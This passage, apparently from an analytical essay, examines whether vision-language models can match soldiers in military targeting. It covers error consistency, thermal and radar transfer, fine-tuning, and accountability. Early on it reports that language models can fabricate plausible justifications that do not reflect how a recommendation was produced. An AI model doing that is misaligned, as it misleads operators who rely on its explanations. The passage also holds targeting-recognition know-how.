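"Black Box Warfare", the best direct evidence about soldiers, instead found strong evidence of aversion to an algorithm's advice, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. The study, whose abstract is reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, involved two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting support system. Khlaaf's worry is mostly about routine use, and an experiment cannot fully reproduce months of that under pressure, but the study still makes it hard to assume that soldiers will simply obey the machine.

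Adding explanations to the system reduced the aversion, which is good only if the explanations are true. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models can fabricate a justification that matches the user's expectations rather than the process that produced the recommendation. Such explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

Probasco has since examined how growing use of AI in operations and training could affect military decision-making and human judgment over the longer term, in a Foreign Affairs essay that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology announced in *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026). Limiting a model to tested tasks doesn't remove the risk to judgment. An officer who has always received a competent first draft may have little practice at noticing what a draft leaves out, and the second check would then lose the independent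 first look that made it useful.

### Judgment and responsibility

Some people think no test result could qualify a machine to make these decisions, because judgment requires someone who can answer for it. Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, takes this position in an analysis that Lebanon24's *مَن يملك قرار الحرب عندما تدخل خوارزميات الشركات إلى الجيوش؟* summarizes. He argues that models cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, even if they can analyze complex information, so officers should keep making the decisions that require human judgment and responsibility for force. A model could not be court-martialed for shooting the people with the white cloth, however much it knew about tractors, surrender and the law of war.

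Keeping a person nominally in charge may not fully settle who is accountable. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* argues that greater autonomy spreads authority across designers, commanders and operators, making it less clear who answers for the outcome. *Controlling Command*, an essay on military ethics, concludes that all decisions must remain accountable to people.

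The reply is that this objection concerns who may decide, not how well a machine performs. A medical student may diagnose a patient correctly and still have no right to sign the prescription. Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly want the standard for sufficient oversight "anchored in technical performance rather than philosophical abstraction". The reply seems right about the gap with soldiers, because a machine could in principle show adaptive judgment without being answerable for what it does. An army could consistently decide that the machine performs as well as a soldier and still forbid it to fire.

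Responsibility may nevertheless affect performance. A soldier who expects to have to explain a shooting has a reason to wait and call the commander. If a model lacks anything with the same effect, it will probably wait and ask less often than soldiers do in doubtful cases, and testers can check for this directly.

### Six disputed questions

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. The table lists the answers to expect if each view is right, including on points its holders have not addressed. "Gap closing" is the strong claim that the models match trained soldiers or soon will.

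| Question | Gap closing | New brittleness | Limited role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition: do models recognize unfamiliar images as people do? | Nearly, and better with each generation | No, and their errors are hard to predict | Well enough for some tasks, which tests must identify |
| Transfer: does web knowledge carry over to thermal, radar and overhead images? | Mostly, with some fine-tuning | Poorly, and fine-tuning only moves the limit | Only on sensors where tests confirm it |
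| Hallucination: do models report objects that are not there? | Rarely, and less often over time | Yes, and convincingly | Yes, so a person must check the image |
| Interpretation: do models interpret unplanned situations as trained people do? | Increasingly, because they have read about so many | No, they substitute statistical patterns for judgment | Not reliably, but they can suggest explanations to consider |
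| Stability: does the same situation get the same answer? | Usually, and engineering can fix the rest | No, irrelevant changes can alter it | Often enough in a narrow task with fixed wording |
| Manipulation: can an opponent mislead the models? | Yes, but soldiers can be fooled too | Yes, in ways that would not fool a soldier | Yes, so a misled model must not be able to act alone |

The strong claim holds only if the answers to all six questions are favorable, since a model that recognizes everything but gives a different answer when the question is reworded is not a substitute for a soldier. A limited role is still defensible after an unfavorable answer, because the model can be withdrawn from the affected tasks. It is harder to defend if neither tests nor users can detect the failures, because then nobody knows which tasks to withdraw the model from.

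## Do the models recognize unfamiliar images as people do?

Suppose a soldier and a model each try to identify the vehicles in 100 photographs, and each gets 80 right. By the usual measure, accuracy, they are equally good. But the soldier may mostly misidentify vehicles behind smoke, while the model misidentifies vehicles in plain view that have an unusual paint scheme. A commander knows that smoke hides things and can plan for the soldier's errors, but has no experience that would suggest paint could be a problem for the model.

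The critics' argument about testing holds only if models' errors differ from people's in this way. If they do, an operator with no record of the model's past failures can foresee only the errors that happen to resemble human ones. Accuracy can't show whether the errors differ, because it counts them without recording which images the model got wrong.

### Calculating error consistency

Error consistency measures how much more often two observers err on the same images than would be expected from their accuracies alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted it in *Beyond accuracy* from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that measures how well two people's ratings agree.

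Both observers look at the same images, and the experimenter marks each answer right or wrong. The observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate observers will agree often even if they have nothing else in common, so the calculation has to remove the agreement that chance would produce. If the first observer is right with probability p1 and the second with probability p2, and their errors are independent, both are right with probability p1 × p2 and both are wrong with probability (1 − p1) × (1 − p2). Expected agreement is the sum:

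expected = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

Kappa then compares the agreement that the experimenter observed with this figure:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The denominator is the largest amount by which agreement could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 when the observers agree on every image and 0 when they agree only as often as independent observers would. It is negative when they tend to err on different images.

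Say that a person identifies 80% of the images correctly and a model 75%, and that they agree on 75% of them. Then:

expected = 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65

kappa = (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29

With 100 images, these figures mean that both are right on 65 and both are wrong on 10. Only the person is right on 15, and only the model is right on 10. An operator who expected the model to fail where people fail would therefore be surprised by 15 of its 25 errors. The same two accuracies could also go with much more overlap, or with none:

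| How the errors overlap | Images both get wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 20 | 95% | 0.86 |
| As in the example | 10 | 75% | 0.29 |
| As chance would produce | 5 | 65% | 0 |
| Not at all | 0 | 55% | −0.29 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. (The first author is Thomas Klein, not the psychologist who studied fire officers.) If two observers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result on some images and answers independently on the rest, kappa is the share of images copied. At a kappa of 0.07, a model behaves as if it copied a person's result on 7 images in 100.

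The measure has two weaknesses. First, it partly depends on accuracy. In the table, kappa cannot exceed 0.86 because the model makes five more errors than the person, so at least five of its errors can't match the person's. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. Second, it ignores what the wrong answer was. Mistaking a farm tractor for a tank is likely to get the driver killed and mistaking it for a truck is not, but the measure counts each as one error.

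### Experiments with people and older models

The 2020 study used images that ten people had already classified in an earlier experiment. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the person chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some images were silhouettes and some were line drawings. Others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, so an image might have the outline of a car and the texture of a dog. Geirhos and colleagues gave the same images to 16 convolutional neural networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time. All 16 were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

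On the images with conflicting shape and texture, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. AlexNet, a 2012 network that is much less accurate on ordinary photographs, scored 0.080, so years of progress in accuracy had not made the networks' errors any more like people's on these images. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066.

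The networks did resemble one another. Kappa was 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50, and it reached 0.793 for two networks with quite different designs. An army that used one company's classifier to check another's might have gained little.

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) measured how much newer models had changed these results. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* compared 52 models with 90 people, who made 85,120 classifications in a darkened laboratory. Of the 17 sets of altered images, five contained sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, conflicting textures and photographs redone in the style of paintings. The other twelve used distortions such as noise, low contrast, blur, rotation and false color, mostly at several strengths. The models' training sets ranged from about one million to one billion images.

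On accuracy the best models had caught up. They matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets, and the number of training images made the biggest difference. The errors were another matter:

| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |
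| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |

CLIP, the model that matches pictures to captions, made the most human errors of all 52. Noisy Student was the most accurate by a wide margin, and it made less human errors than ResNet-50 did. (ResNet-50's score is higher here than in 2020 because it is an average over different images, so the two years can't be compared directly.)

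The average also obscures a difference between the image sets. On five of them (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, conflicting textures and blurred images), people were still more accurate than the models. On these sets, more accurate models made errors more like people's, and the models with the most training data came closest. On the other twelve sets, where the best models were more accurate than people, the more accurate models' errors were no more like people's. So a model can become as accurate as people either by learning to use the cues they use, such as an object's outline, or by getting better at using cues they don't rely on.

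CLIP's result supports the view that web pretraining narrows the gap, but Geirhos and colleagues could not fully explain the result. The quantity of data wasn't enough, since Noisy Student had nearly as much. Better labels don't explain it either, since a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet with labels from CLIP was no more robust than before. Training on captions seems to have helped only in combination with a newer type of network, the vision transformer, because a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did remarkably badly.

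Training data mattered more than network design in most of their comparisons. On line drawings, two different networks trained on the same photographs had a kappa of 0.68. Two copies of the same network, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs in the style of paintings, had a kappa of 0.10. The researchers suggest that models trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts. If they are right, today's foundation models may share many of their errors, because their developers all draw heavily on the web.

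Klein and colleagues reanalyzed the 2021 data and calculated confidence intervals, which the original comparisons had lacked. With 400 images, the 95% interval for a single kappa is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference the experiments had found between people and machines. Averaging over many sets of images reduces this uncertainty, and the main result, that people resemble one another more than any model resembles them, held up. But no model's interval was clearly separate from those of the models ranked next to it, so the order of most models between CLIP and an average network is close to meaningless, although the gap between those two is probably real.

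Unequal accuracy explains part of the human–machine gap, because two people usually have similar accuracy and a person and a model often don't. It probably can't explain the whole gap. If people averaged 70% on the altered images, for example, a model at 83% could still reach a kappa of about 0.65, far above Noisy Student's 0.169. The maximum possible kappa is lower on sets where the accuracies were further apart.

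The design favors the models because people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. The researchers wanted a fair comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. A soldier watching a tractor from behind cover can look for minutes, move to one side, or ask someone with binoculars.

### How later models do

Vision-language models can describe a scene, which none of these networks could, and are far more capable. But they still lose much of their accuracy on objects that are hard to connect with the rest of the picture. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions based on everyday photographs and street scenes taken for self-driving research. The objects belong to common categories but are marginal to the scene or have an unusual form. To find them automatically, the researchers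 used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name fitted its image. An object went into the hard set if both models scored it as a poor fit.

Each object came with two questions, one asking whether the image contained it and one asking whether it did not, so a model that always said yes would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 92.0% on ordinary cases and 65.1% on the hard set, and Google's Gemini scored 91.1% and 63.5%. The models mostly failed by overlooking things. GPT-4o's recall (how often it answered yes when yes was right) fell from 95.7% to 71.0%, and the recall of LLaVA-NeXT, a smaller open model, fell from 84.3% to 41.5%. The models did even worse at counting. Gemini, the best at it, counted objects correctly in 58% of ordinary cases and only 43% of hard ones.

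Telling the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Gemini's score on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary cases from 92.0% to 78.1%. A unit that adopts the instruction because it improved one model's score could lower another's.

These results show that a common object can be hard for a model when it is in an unexpected part of the picture, so rare objects are not the only ones that cause trouble. The results are weaker evidence about the gap with people. The main results cover ten models and no human observers, and the researchers chose the hard cases because two other models had trouble with them. People might find some of them hard too, such as a few pixels of a bicycle behind a bus. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the commercial models' training data, so the only evidence that the images are unfamiliar to those models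 is the fall in accuracy. Citing that fall as proof of how badly the models handle unfamiliar images would be circular. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

The vision scientists Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) report much better results in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*. They compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images, half of them ordinary photographs and half film stills of people in complicated social situations. Twenty people described each image in a sentence, and fifty others voted for the best description. The researchers measured how close each model's sentence was in meaning to the winning one. On the film stills, descriptions from the models that predate large multimodal models scored below the worst-ranked human descriptions, while those from the five newer models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 3, scored close to the best-ranked.

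Films are widely available online, so the newer models might have seen these scenes in training. The researchers checked this with 100 images of their own that they had never posted online, and the newer models did about as well on those.

They also sorted the errors by type. A model might fail to detect an object, misidentify it, mention something that isn't there, or recognize an object but leave it out of the description. One early Gemini model, dated 2023 in the paper, mistook a wall lamp for a second gun. All four types of error were common in the older models and had nearly disappeared in the newer ones. This is probably the best available evidence that each generation gets better at recognition.

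A soldier might want more evidence before relying on the models. Film directors compose shots to show the audience what is happening, but the scenes a drone records aren't arranged to be easy to understand. The prompt asked the models for one sentence and told them to leave out objects that don't help explain the scene, so they had few chances to mention a second gun. The 200 images are also too few to reveal rare errors. Murlidaran and Eckstein caution against concluding that the models generally see as well as people do.

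The one type of error that persisted bears most directly on whether models see as people do. Even the newest models sometimes based their descriptions on different parts of an image than people did. The researchers tested this by covering a third of each image at a time and recording how much the description changed, for people and for models. On the road with the tractor, a model and a soldier might both conclude that the carrier's crew is surrendering, the model because of the white cloth and the soldier because the hatches are open and the gun points away. They would disagree if somebody waved a white cloth beside a gun that was tracking the company.

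Studies that deliberately look for differences from people still find them. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced new distortions intended to be unfamiliar even to models trained on the web. Gemini 1.5 Pro often misidentified images that people found trivial. It labelled one heavily distorted fish a dog, describing a head and front legs and adding that "the color pattern also suggests a dog's fur". When stickers covered the images, Gemini and GPT models tended to describe what was on the stickers and miss the larger shape behind them.

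*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tested whether models could judge if an object in one image was the same as an object in another, as an analyst must when deciding whether the truck beside the bridge is the one from yesterday. The researchers concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini do not always examine images carefully, and that even when they do, their vision is much less robust than that of humans. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models also had trouble with images that contradict common sense, scoring only about 30% on the colors of oddly colored objects.

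Many of these models are a year or more old. Newer ones are probably more accurate, but it is less clear whether their errors are also more human. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested recent models on Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as one thing, as when a few patches of green between branches look like a truck. People averaged 71.9%, while GPT-5 scored 78.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 82.5%. On a second score, which evidently measures likeness to people, the human ceiling was 0.489. GPT-5 came close with 0.470, but Sonnet 5 got only 0.319, well below the 0.471 of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. There is no consistent trend, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.589 and Opus 4.7 only 0.329. Still, Sonnet 5's combination of high accuracy and low likeness to people is the same pattern that Noisy Student, a very different model, showed five years earlier on a very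 different task.

Recognition keeps improving, as supporters claim, and the newer models describe clear pictures of people and everyday objects about as well as a careful civilian does. But the critics are right that this doesn't make the remaining errors predictable. A more accurate model's errors may be harder for a person to anticipate than a less accurate model's.

### Whether a weapon should make human errors

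Wanting a machine to make human mistakes may seem odd, since it would be perverse to copy errors the machine could avoid. People often misidentify things, and the crew of the *Vincennes* killed everyone on an airliner because they misidentified it.

The case for human-like errors concerns a weapon that must act when nobody can check it, for instance because it has lost its radio link. Its commander must decide beforehand where it is safe to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system would misidentify its target in 10 of 100 missions, 8 of them in conditions any soldier would recognize as difficult, such as fog or dusk. If the commander doesn't use it in those conditions, 2 errors remain. A second system would err in only 5 of 100 missions, but a soldier could foresee only 1 of those errors, so 4 would remain, which makes the first system safer despite its lower overall accuracy.

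People in front of the weapon also depend on it to recognize what a human would, such as a raised white cloth or a red cross painted on a roof. A machine that fails on images people find trivial may miss these signals, and the person giving them has no way of knowing.

But people can also learn to foresee errors that they wouldn't make themselves. Testers can record where a system fails and teach operators to avoid those conditions, just as soldiers already learn plenty of unintuitive facts about their equipment. This works if the failures fall into groups that somebody can describe, such as "it misses vehicles under netting". If they are scattered over images with nothing obvious in common, a commander has little to go on except the overall error rate.

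A model that only advises is, by contrast, more useful when its errors differ from the person's, as was the case for the officer reviewing strike plans. In the worked example, the person and the model are both wrong on 10 images in 100. If somebody re-examines every image on which only one of them is right, those 10 errors could still be missed, though a few might be noticed because the person and the model gave different wrong answers. With independent errors, both would be wrong on only 5 images. With the most human-like errors possible, both would be wrong on 20, and the model would catch none of the person's errors. Independent errors also create more work, because somebody would have to re-examine 35 images, compared with only 5 when the errors overlap as much as possible.

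*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested how well current models list the items in an image, such as the buttons and fields on a computer screen. A second run of GPT-6.1 repeated 83% of the first run's errors, while a model from a different company or family repeated 39%. At one alarm setting, a second run of GPT-6.1 caught 4 of its 23 errors, and a different model caught 14. Asking a model to review its own draft brought no net gain on the computer screens, because the model confirmed false items almost as often as true ones.

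If networks still resemble one another more than they resemble people, as an old finding suggests, a person should be an even better check on a model than a second model. This is a reason to keep an attentive person in the loop even if that person is no more accurate than the model, provided they look at the image before reading the model's answer.

Whether an army should want a model that errs like a soldier depends on the model's role. A weapon that acts alone should fail where its commander expects it to, while an adviser should make different errors from the people it advises. If a company puts a model that has done well as an adviser in charge of a weapon, the difference between its errors and a soldier's may become a defect.

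### The comparison nobody has published

No one appears to have published a measurement of error consistency between vision-language models and trained soldiers on military scenes. The people in these studies were laboratory volunteers and online workers, and the images were ordinary photographs of dogs, chairs, surfers and film actors, not the thermal or radar images that armies also use. Training in vehicle recognition could make soldiers' errors more alike than civilians', because soldiers have all learned to look at the same wheels and turrets, or it could leave them with odd habits of their own.

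The study would not be hard to design. Klein and colleagues recommend showing each observer at least 1,000 images, difficult enough that accuracy is around 75% and never above 90%, because kappa becomes unstable when there are few errors to compare. If the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of images, as is usual, it would be about 0.13 wide at 1,000 images. That is narrow enough to distinguish a model whose errors resemble a soldier's from one whose errors barely do. Several soldiers would have to see the same images, because the agreement between soldiers is the standard a model should meet.

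The researchers would need to change two things from the earlier experiments. They should record each wrong answer, so that mistaking a tractor for a truck doesn't count the same as mistaking it for a tank. They should also let observers decline to answer. In the 2021 experiment, people who were unsure had to guess, which is sensible for studying vision but removes the response a soldier on the road most needs. Comparing the images soldiers would ask about, rather than guess, with those a model would ask about might be more informative than kappa.

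Comparing the models with soldiers would cost little. The 2021 team paid its participants €647.50 in total, and an army already has soldiers and images. A company that advertises human-like judgment could run the comparison in a few weeks and publish the result.

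## Does knowledge learned from the web carry over to thermal, radar and overhead images?

Armies often observe at night, through smoke or from several kilometers away, so they use thermal cameras, radar and overhead images from aircraft and satellites. The web has far fewer of these images than ordinary photographs, and hardly any have captions. A model may therefore be able to describe what a combine harvester is, how it moves and who drives it, but still fail to recognize one in a thermal image.

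### What each sensor records

Captions of ordinary photographs tend to mention what reflected light shows, such as color and texture. A thermal camera records the radiation that objects emit, so brightness represents temperature. Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026) point out in *ThermEval* that thermal images therefore lack many of the cues that standard vision models rely on. Software often adds false colors, and hot objects may be white, red or yellow depending on the palette. Thermal images can also show a kind of shadow where a truck was parked, because the truck kept the sun off the ground and left a cool patch in its shape.

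Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and computes an image from the echoes. It works in the dark and through cloud. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the images can be noisy, coarse and geometrically distorted. Brightness depends mostly on shape, material and angle. *SARChat-Bench-2M* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ship. The smooth sea reflects the pulses away from the radar and looks dark, while the ship's right-angled metal corners send them straight back and look like bright spots. A tank can appear as a cluster of such spots, which changes when the tank turns. The ground behind a tall object receives no pulses, so it is black, and this shadow points away from the radar wherever the sun is. If a model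 has learned from photographs to associate bright spots with lamps or white paint, that association will be wrong for radar images.

Overhead photographs use ordinary light, but they show a vehicle's roof instead of its side, and the vehicle is often tiny. Suppose a drone image is 4,000 pixels wide and a truck in it is 60 pixels long. Shrinking the image to 224 pixels wide for the encoder would leave the truck less than 4 pixels long, a small part of a single 16-by-16-pixel square. Cutting the image into pieces and enlarging each one avoids some of this loss, but the system first needs a way to choose where to cut.

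### Military vehicles at one to five kilometers

In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, a study from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on military vehicles. They wanted to improve automatic target recognition, which is software that finds and labels possible military targets in sensor data. The detector they used, YOLO-World, could find an unfamiliar vehicle but often misnamed it. They therefore had it draw a box around anything that fit the word "vehicle" and used a vision-language model to name whatever was in the box, since such models could often name a vehicle but were poor at marking where it was.

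The researchers used four prompts to ask the model what the vehicle was. In the open version, the model named the vehicle without a list. In the closed version, it chose from a list of labels that also included "novel". They then repeated both versions with a step-by-step prompt that told the model to describe the vehicle's attributes and reason from them to a label.

The main test used 2,595 images of eight classes of military vehicle, at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 meters. None of the 13 models had any training on the task. With the closed list and the step-by-step prompt, these were some of the accuracies:

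| Model | 1 km | 2 km | 3–5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 73.5% | 36.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5% | 66.1% | 30.7% |
| CogVLM | 68.1% | 58.0% | 20.7% |
| CLIP | 18.4% | 14.2% | 1.4% |

At distances up to 2 km, the three large commercial models were right about 70% of the time, while guessing among the eight classes and "novel" would give about 11%. This is good evidence that web knowledge includes military vehicles. Beyond 2 km, the models' accuracy fell by more than half. The study included no human observers, so it can't show whether a trained soldier would have done better with the same distant images.

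The comparison with CLIP is of limited use. CLIP's score of 1.4% is far worse than guessing, so something other than blurred images must have contributed. It may have chosen "novel" most of the time, or the researchers may have counted vehicles that the detector missed as errors. CLIP also can't write text, and the paper doesn't explain how it followed a prompt to reason step by step.

The step-by-step prompt helped the large models but hurt several small ones. At 2 km, it lowered Phi-3.5-Vision's closed-list accuracy from 53.7% to 41.8%. This matters because the models that fit aboard a vehicle are usually small.

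Without a list, GPT-4o scored 67.2% at 1 km and 66.9% at 2 km, but these open-set scores don't show how often it can name a military vehicle correctly. The models' names often differed from the official ones, so for each class the researchers accepted whatever name the model had used most often. If a model called 60 of 100 armored personnel carriers "tank", 25 "carrier" and 15 "truck", "tank" would become the accepted answer and the model would score 60%, although it named only 25 correctly. The closed-list scores don't have this problem, but they don't measure unaided naming either, because the list includes the right answer. Ranasinghe and colleagues also don't report how well the models used the "novel" label, which would have shown whether they could identify when nothing on the list fitted.

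The paper also doesn't state whether the camera that took these pictures recorded visible or infrared light. It calls them "monocular", which means only that they came from a single camera. The results are evidence about distance and military subjects, but not about transfer to a thermal sensor.

### A tank in the rain

The researchers also used 200 synthetic images of desert terrain, made with a commercial simulator, and then added simulated rain. The rain had little effect on average accuracy. With the closed list and the step-by-step prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 73.3% to 66.1%, while GPT-4o rose from 69.0% to 70.9%, though that rise is probably noise with so few images.

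GPT-4o labelled a tank in the rain as a boat, an odd error that the average does not show. Its explanation cited "the curved hull and the surrounding water" and added that the dark silhouette against lighter water was typical of a boat. This reasoning would make sense if there were water around the vehicle, but the simulated terrain was a desert. An operator who read the explanation without looking at the picture would probably find it convincing.

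Ranasinghe and colleagues note that the image was severely degraded, and a person might not have recognized the tank either. But a soldier would know he was in a desert and would reject "boat" even if he couldn't identify the object. The system's design may partly explain the error, because the vision-language model received only the detector's crop of the image. Cropping makes small objects larger but removes the surroundings that show which answers are absurd. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT failed to identify the object as any kind of vehicle, which counts as an equally bad result in the accuracy figures but would be much less likely to mislead anyone.

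All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones would probably do better, particularly at naming clearly visible vehicles. It is harder to predict how much they would improve at 5 km, where the image may not contain enough detail.

### Thermal images

Ranasinghe and colleagues tested thermal recognition on a driving dataset that contains both thermal and color frames. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 64.9%. They report that adding a vision-language model to the detector helped less on thermal images than on color or grayscale ones, but they give no figures for the detector alone. In one thermal example, the system labeled an armored personnel carrier a tank, but identified it correctly when the prompt asked for a description of the vehicle first.

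Tests of newer models give mixed results. Shrivastava and colleagues tested 25 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on about 55,000 questions about thermal images. Most could reliably tell a thermal image from a color one, but they had much more trouble with questions about heat, such as which of two people has the warmer forehead or what the temperature is at a marked point. Models often gave a fixed answer, such as the normal human body temperature of 36.8°C, whatever the image showed. Changing the color palette also lowered their accuracy, even though the scene stayed the same. Larger models failed in the same ways as smaller ones, which suggests that increasing model size alone won't fix these failures.

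*Thermo-VL* (2026), by contrast, reports that four open models scored between 78% and 86% on questions about thermal images. Two of them scored slightly higher on thermal images than on color ones. Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.3% on thermal and 83.0% on color, while LLaVA-NeXT fell from 90.0% on color to 78.7% on thermal. The sets of questions may not be equally hard, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, these scores seem to conflict with the claim in *ThermEval* that vision-language models do not generalize to thermal images.

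This is probably because the two tests measure different abilities. People and cars have much the same outlines in thermal images as in photographs, so a model can often name them from shape alone, but it can't use shape to work out what the heat means. In the example of the tractor towing the carrier, a thermal camera at night would show a hot engine in the tractor and perhaps a cold one in the carrier. A soldier could infer that the carrier isn't moving under its own power, even if the tow cable were invisible. A model that named both vehicles correctly from their outlines might miss this.

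Thermal images don't show color, so a white flag would look much like a green cloth, a patch at roughly air temperature. A soldier would have trouble identifying the flag too. The model would have to recognize an attempt to surrender from raised arms alone, although the photographs and stories it learned from nearly always include a white flag. A soldier who understood the sensor would know that the flag might be there without being visible.

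### Radar images

Web knowledge carries over least to radar. *SARVLM* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could match 5,000 radar images with 5,000 captions. The score averages how often the right match was a model's first choice, in its top five and in its top ten. Guessing would score about 0.1%, and the best version of CLIP trained only on web images scored 0.49%. Further training on overhead photographs barely helped, with the best of those versions scoring 0.61%.

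The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on about 280,000 radar images with 1.4 million captions, and its score rose to about 31%. Part of this gain may come from learning the captions' style, because the researchers generated many captions from templates and the test captions came from the same collection. Many captions must have fitted several images equally well, which would lower every model's score.

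A second test used radar images of ten types of military vehicle and counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's top five, so guessing would score 50%. Web-trained CLIP scored 48.5%, no better than guessing.

However, Ma, Lu and colleagues kept the web-trained encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, using labelled radar images. The classifier's first guess among ten vehicle types was right 79.5% of the time. The encoder's output evidently differs between radar images of different vehicles, but those differences aren't connected to words. Labels can supply that connection for the ten vehicle types, but the resulting classifier can identify only those ten.

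Fine-tuning a full vision-language model can also produce spectacular gains. Ma, Xiao and colleagues assembled about two million radar questions and answers and used them to fine-tune 16 models. They give scores before and after for one, InternVL2.5-8B:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the category | 17.8% | 97.3% |
| Identifying the object at a given position | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Finding a single named object | 0% | 74.9% |
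| Describing the image in detail | 0.04% | 63.4% |
| Counting objects | 63.7% | 74.1% |

(The figure for finding an object uses the more lenient of two standards for how closely the model's box must match the correct one.)

Counting was the exception because many of the images show ships at sea, and a model can count bright spots on a dark background without recognizing them as ships. The near-zero scores probably understate the model's knowledge, since some tasks required positions in a format that it had not learned. After fine-tuning, 15 of the 16 models chose the right category more than 93% of the time.

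But there were only six categories: ships, aircraft, cars, tanks, bridges and harbors. The example classification question includes this list. It is unclear whether the tanks are armored vehicles. About 94% of them have roughly square outlines, compared with about 60% of the cars, which suggests that many of the tanks are round storage tanks. A military buyer who read "tank" in the results could easily assume it meant an armored vehicle.

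### What fine-tuning does to the rest of the model

Armies want foundation models because they can deal with objects that nobody listed in advance. Fine-tuning makes a model accurate on a new sensor, but the training data covers only a limited set of objects. If the model can then identify only those objects, the army has bought a very large model that does the job of a narrow classifier.

Ramirez and colleagues fine-tuned a version of LLaVA-NeXT on 3,112 radar images of 11 targets from MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s. The targets included tanks, personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The model correctly identified the target in up to 98% of the test images. In a second experiment, they trained it to write a caption for each target, such as "a tracked amphibious infantry fighting vehicle" for the BMP-2, and its accuracy was again about 98%.

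They then asked the captioning model simple questions that it had not trained on, such as whether the vehicle had wheels or tracks. It almost always replied with one of its trained captions. The model could answer questions about wheels before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had not erased this ability, because the researchers froze the original parameters and trained only a small set of added ones, about 0.06% of the total. But those additions changed how the model responded to almost every question.

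The narrow range of training answers probably explains this. If there are only 11 possible answers, and the same one is right for every image of a given vehicle, the model can do very well in training without using the question. Ramirez and colleagues suspect their captions were too simple and predictable, and plan to vary the questions and wording. This may well restore the model's ability to answer questions about the 11 targets, but it would not by itself teach the model what a harvester looks like on radar.

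The 98% may not apply even to other vehicles of the same types. The researchers list one serial number for each target, so the test images seem to show the same individual vehicles as the training images, but with the radar pointed down at 15 degrees instead of 17. Most of the errors involved the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, whose images were converted with a different program from the rest. The researchers suspect the model may have learned to recognize traces of that program's compression. At the end of the first experiment, the model also invented vehicles such as the "D-72", apparently by combining the names of the D7 bulldozer and the T-72 tank. A narrow classifier can't invent vehicles, so in this respect the fine-tuned model was worse than the older technology.

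For a test on ten military vehicles, Ma, Lu and colleagues left those vehicles, and two related sets of simulated radar images, out of the fine-tuning data, which still included a huge number of other radar images. The fine-tuned model's top-five score was 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing and 60.1% for a model fine-tuned only on overhead photographs. Fine-tuning on other radar images had added almost nothing to its ability to name these vehicles. The same approach did much better on ships, where the score rose from 57.9% for web-trained CLIP to 86.1%, perhaps because the training data contained so many other ships.

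Fine-tuning for radar also had a cost on ordinary overhead images. In a test of finding described objects in large aerial photographs, the model fine-tuned on overhead photographs scored 0.77 on the main measure, and the radar version scored 0.57. The researchers tried to get the best of both by averaging the two models' parameters:

combined = α × overhead-photograph model + (1 − α) × radar model

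The model is the radar model when α is 0 and the overhead-photograph model when α is 1. As α rose, accuracy improved on photographs but generally fell on radar, so someone had to choose how much accuracy on one to give up for the other.

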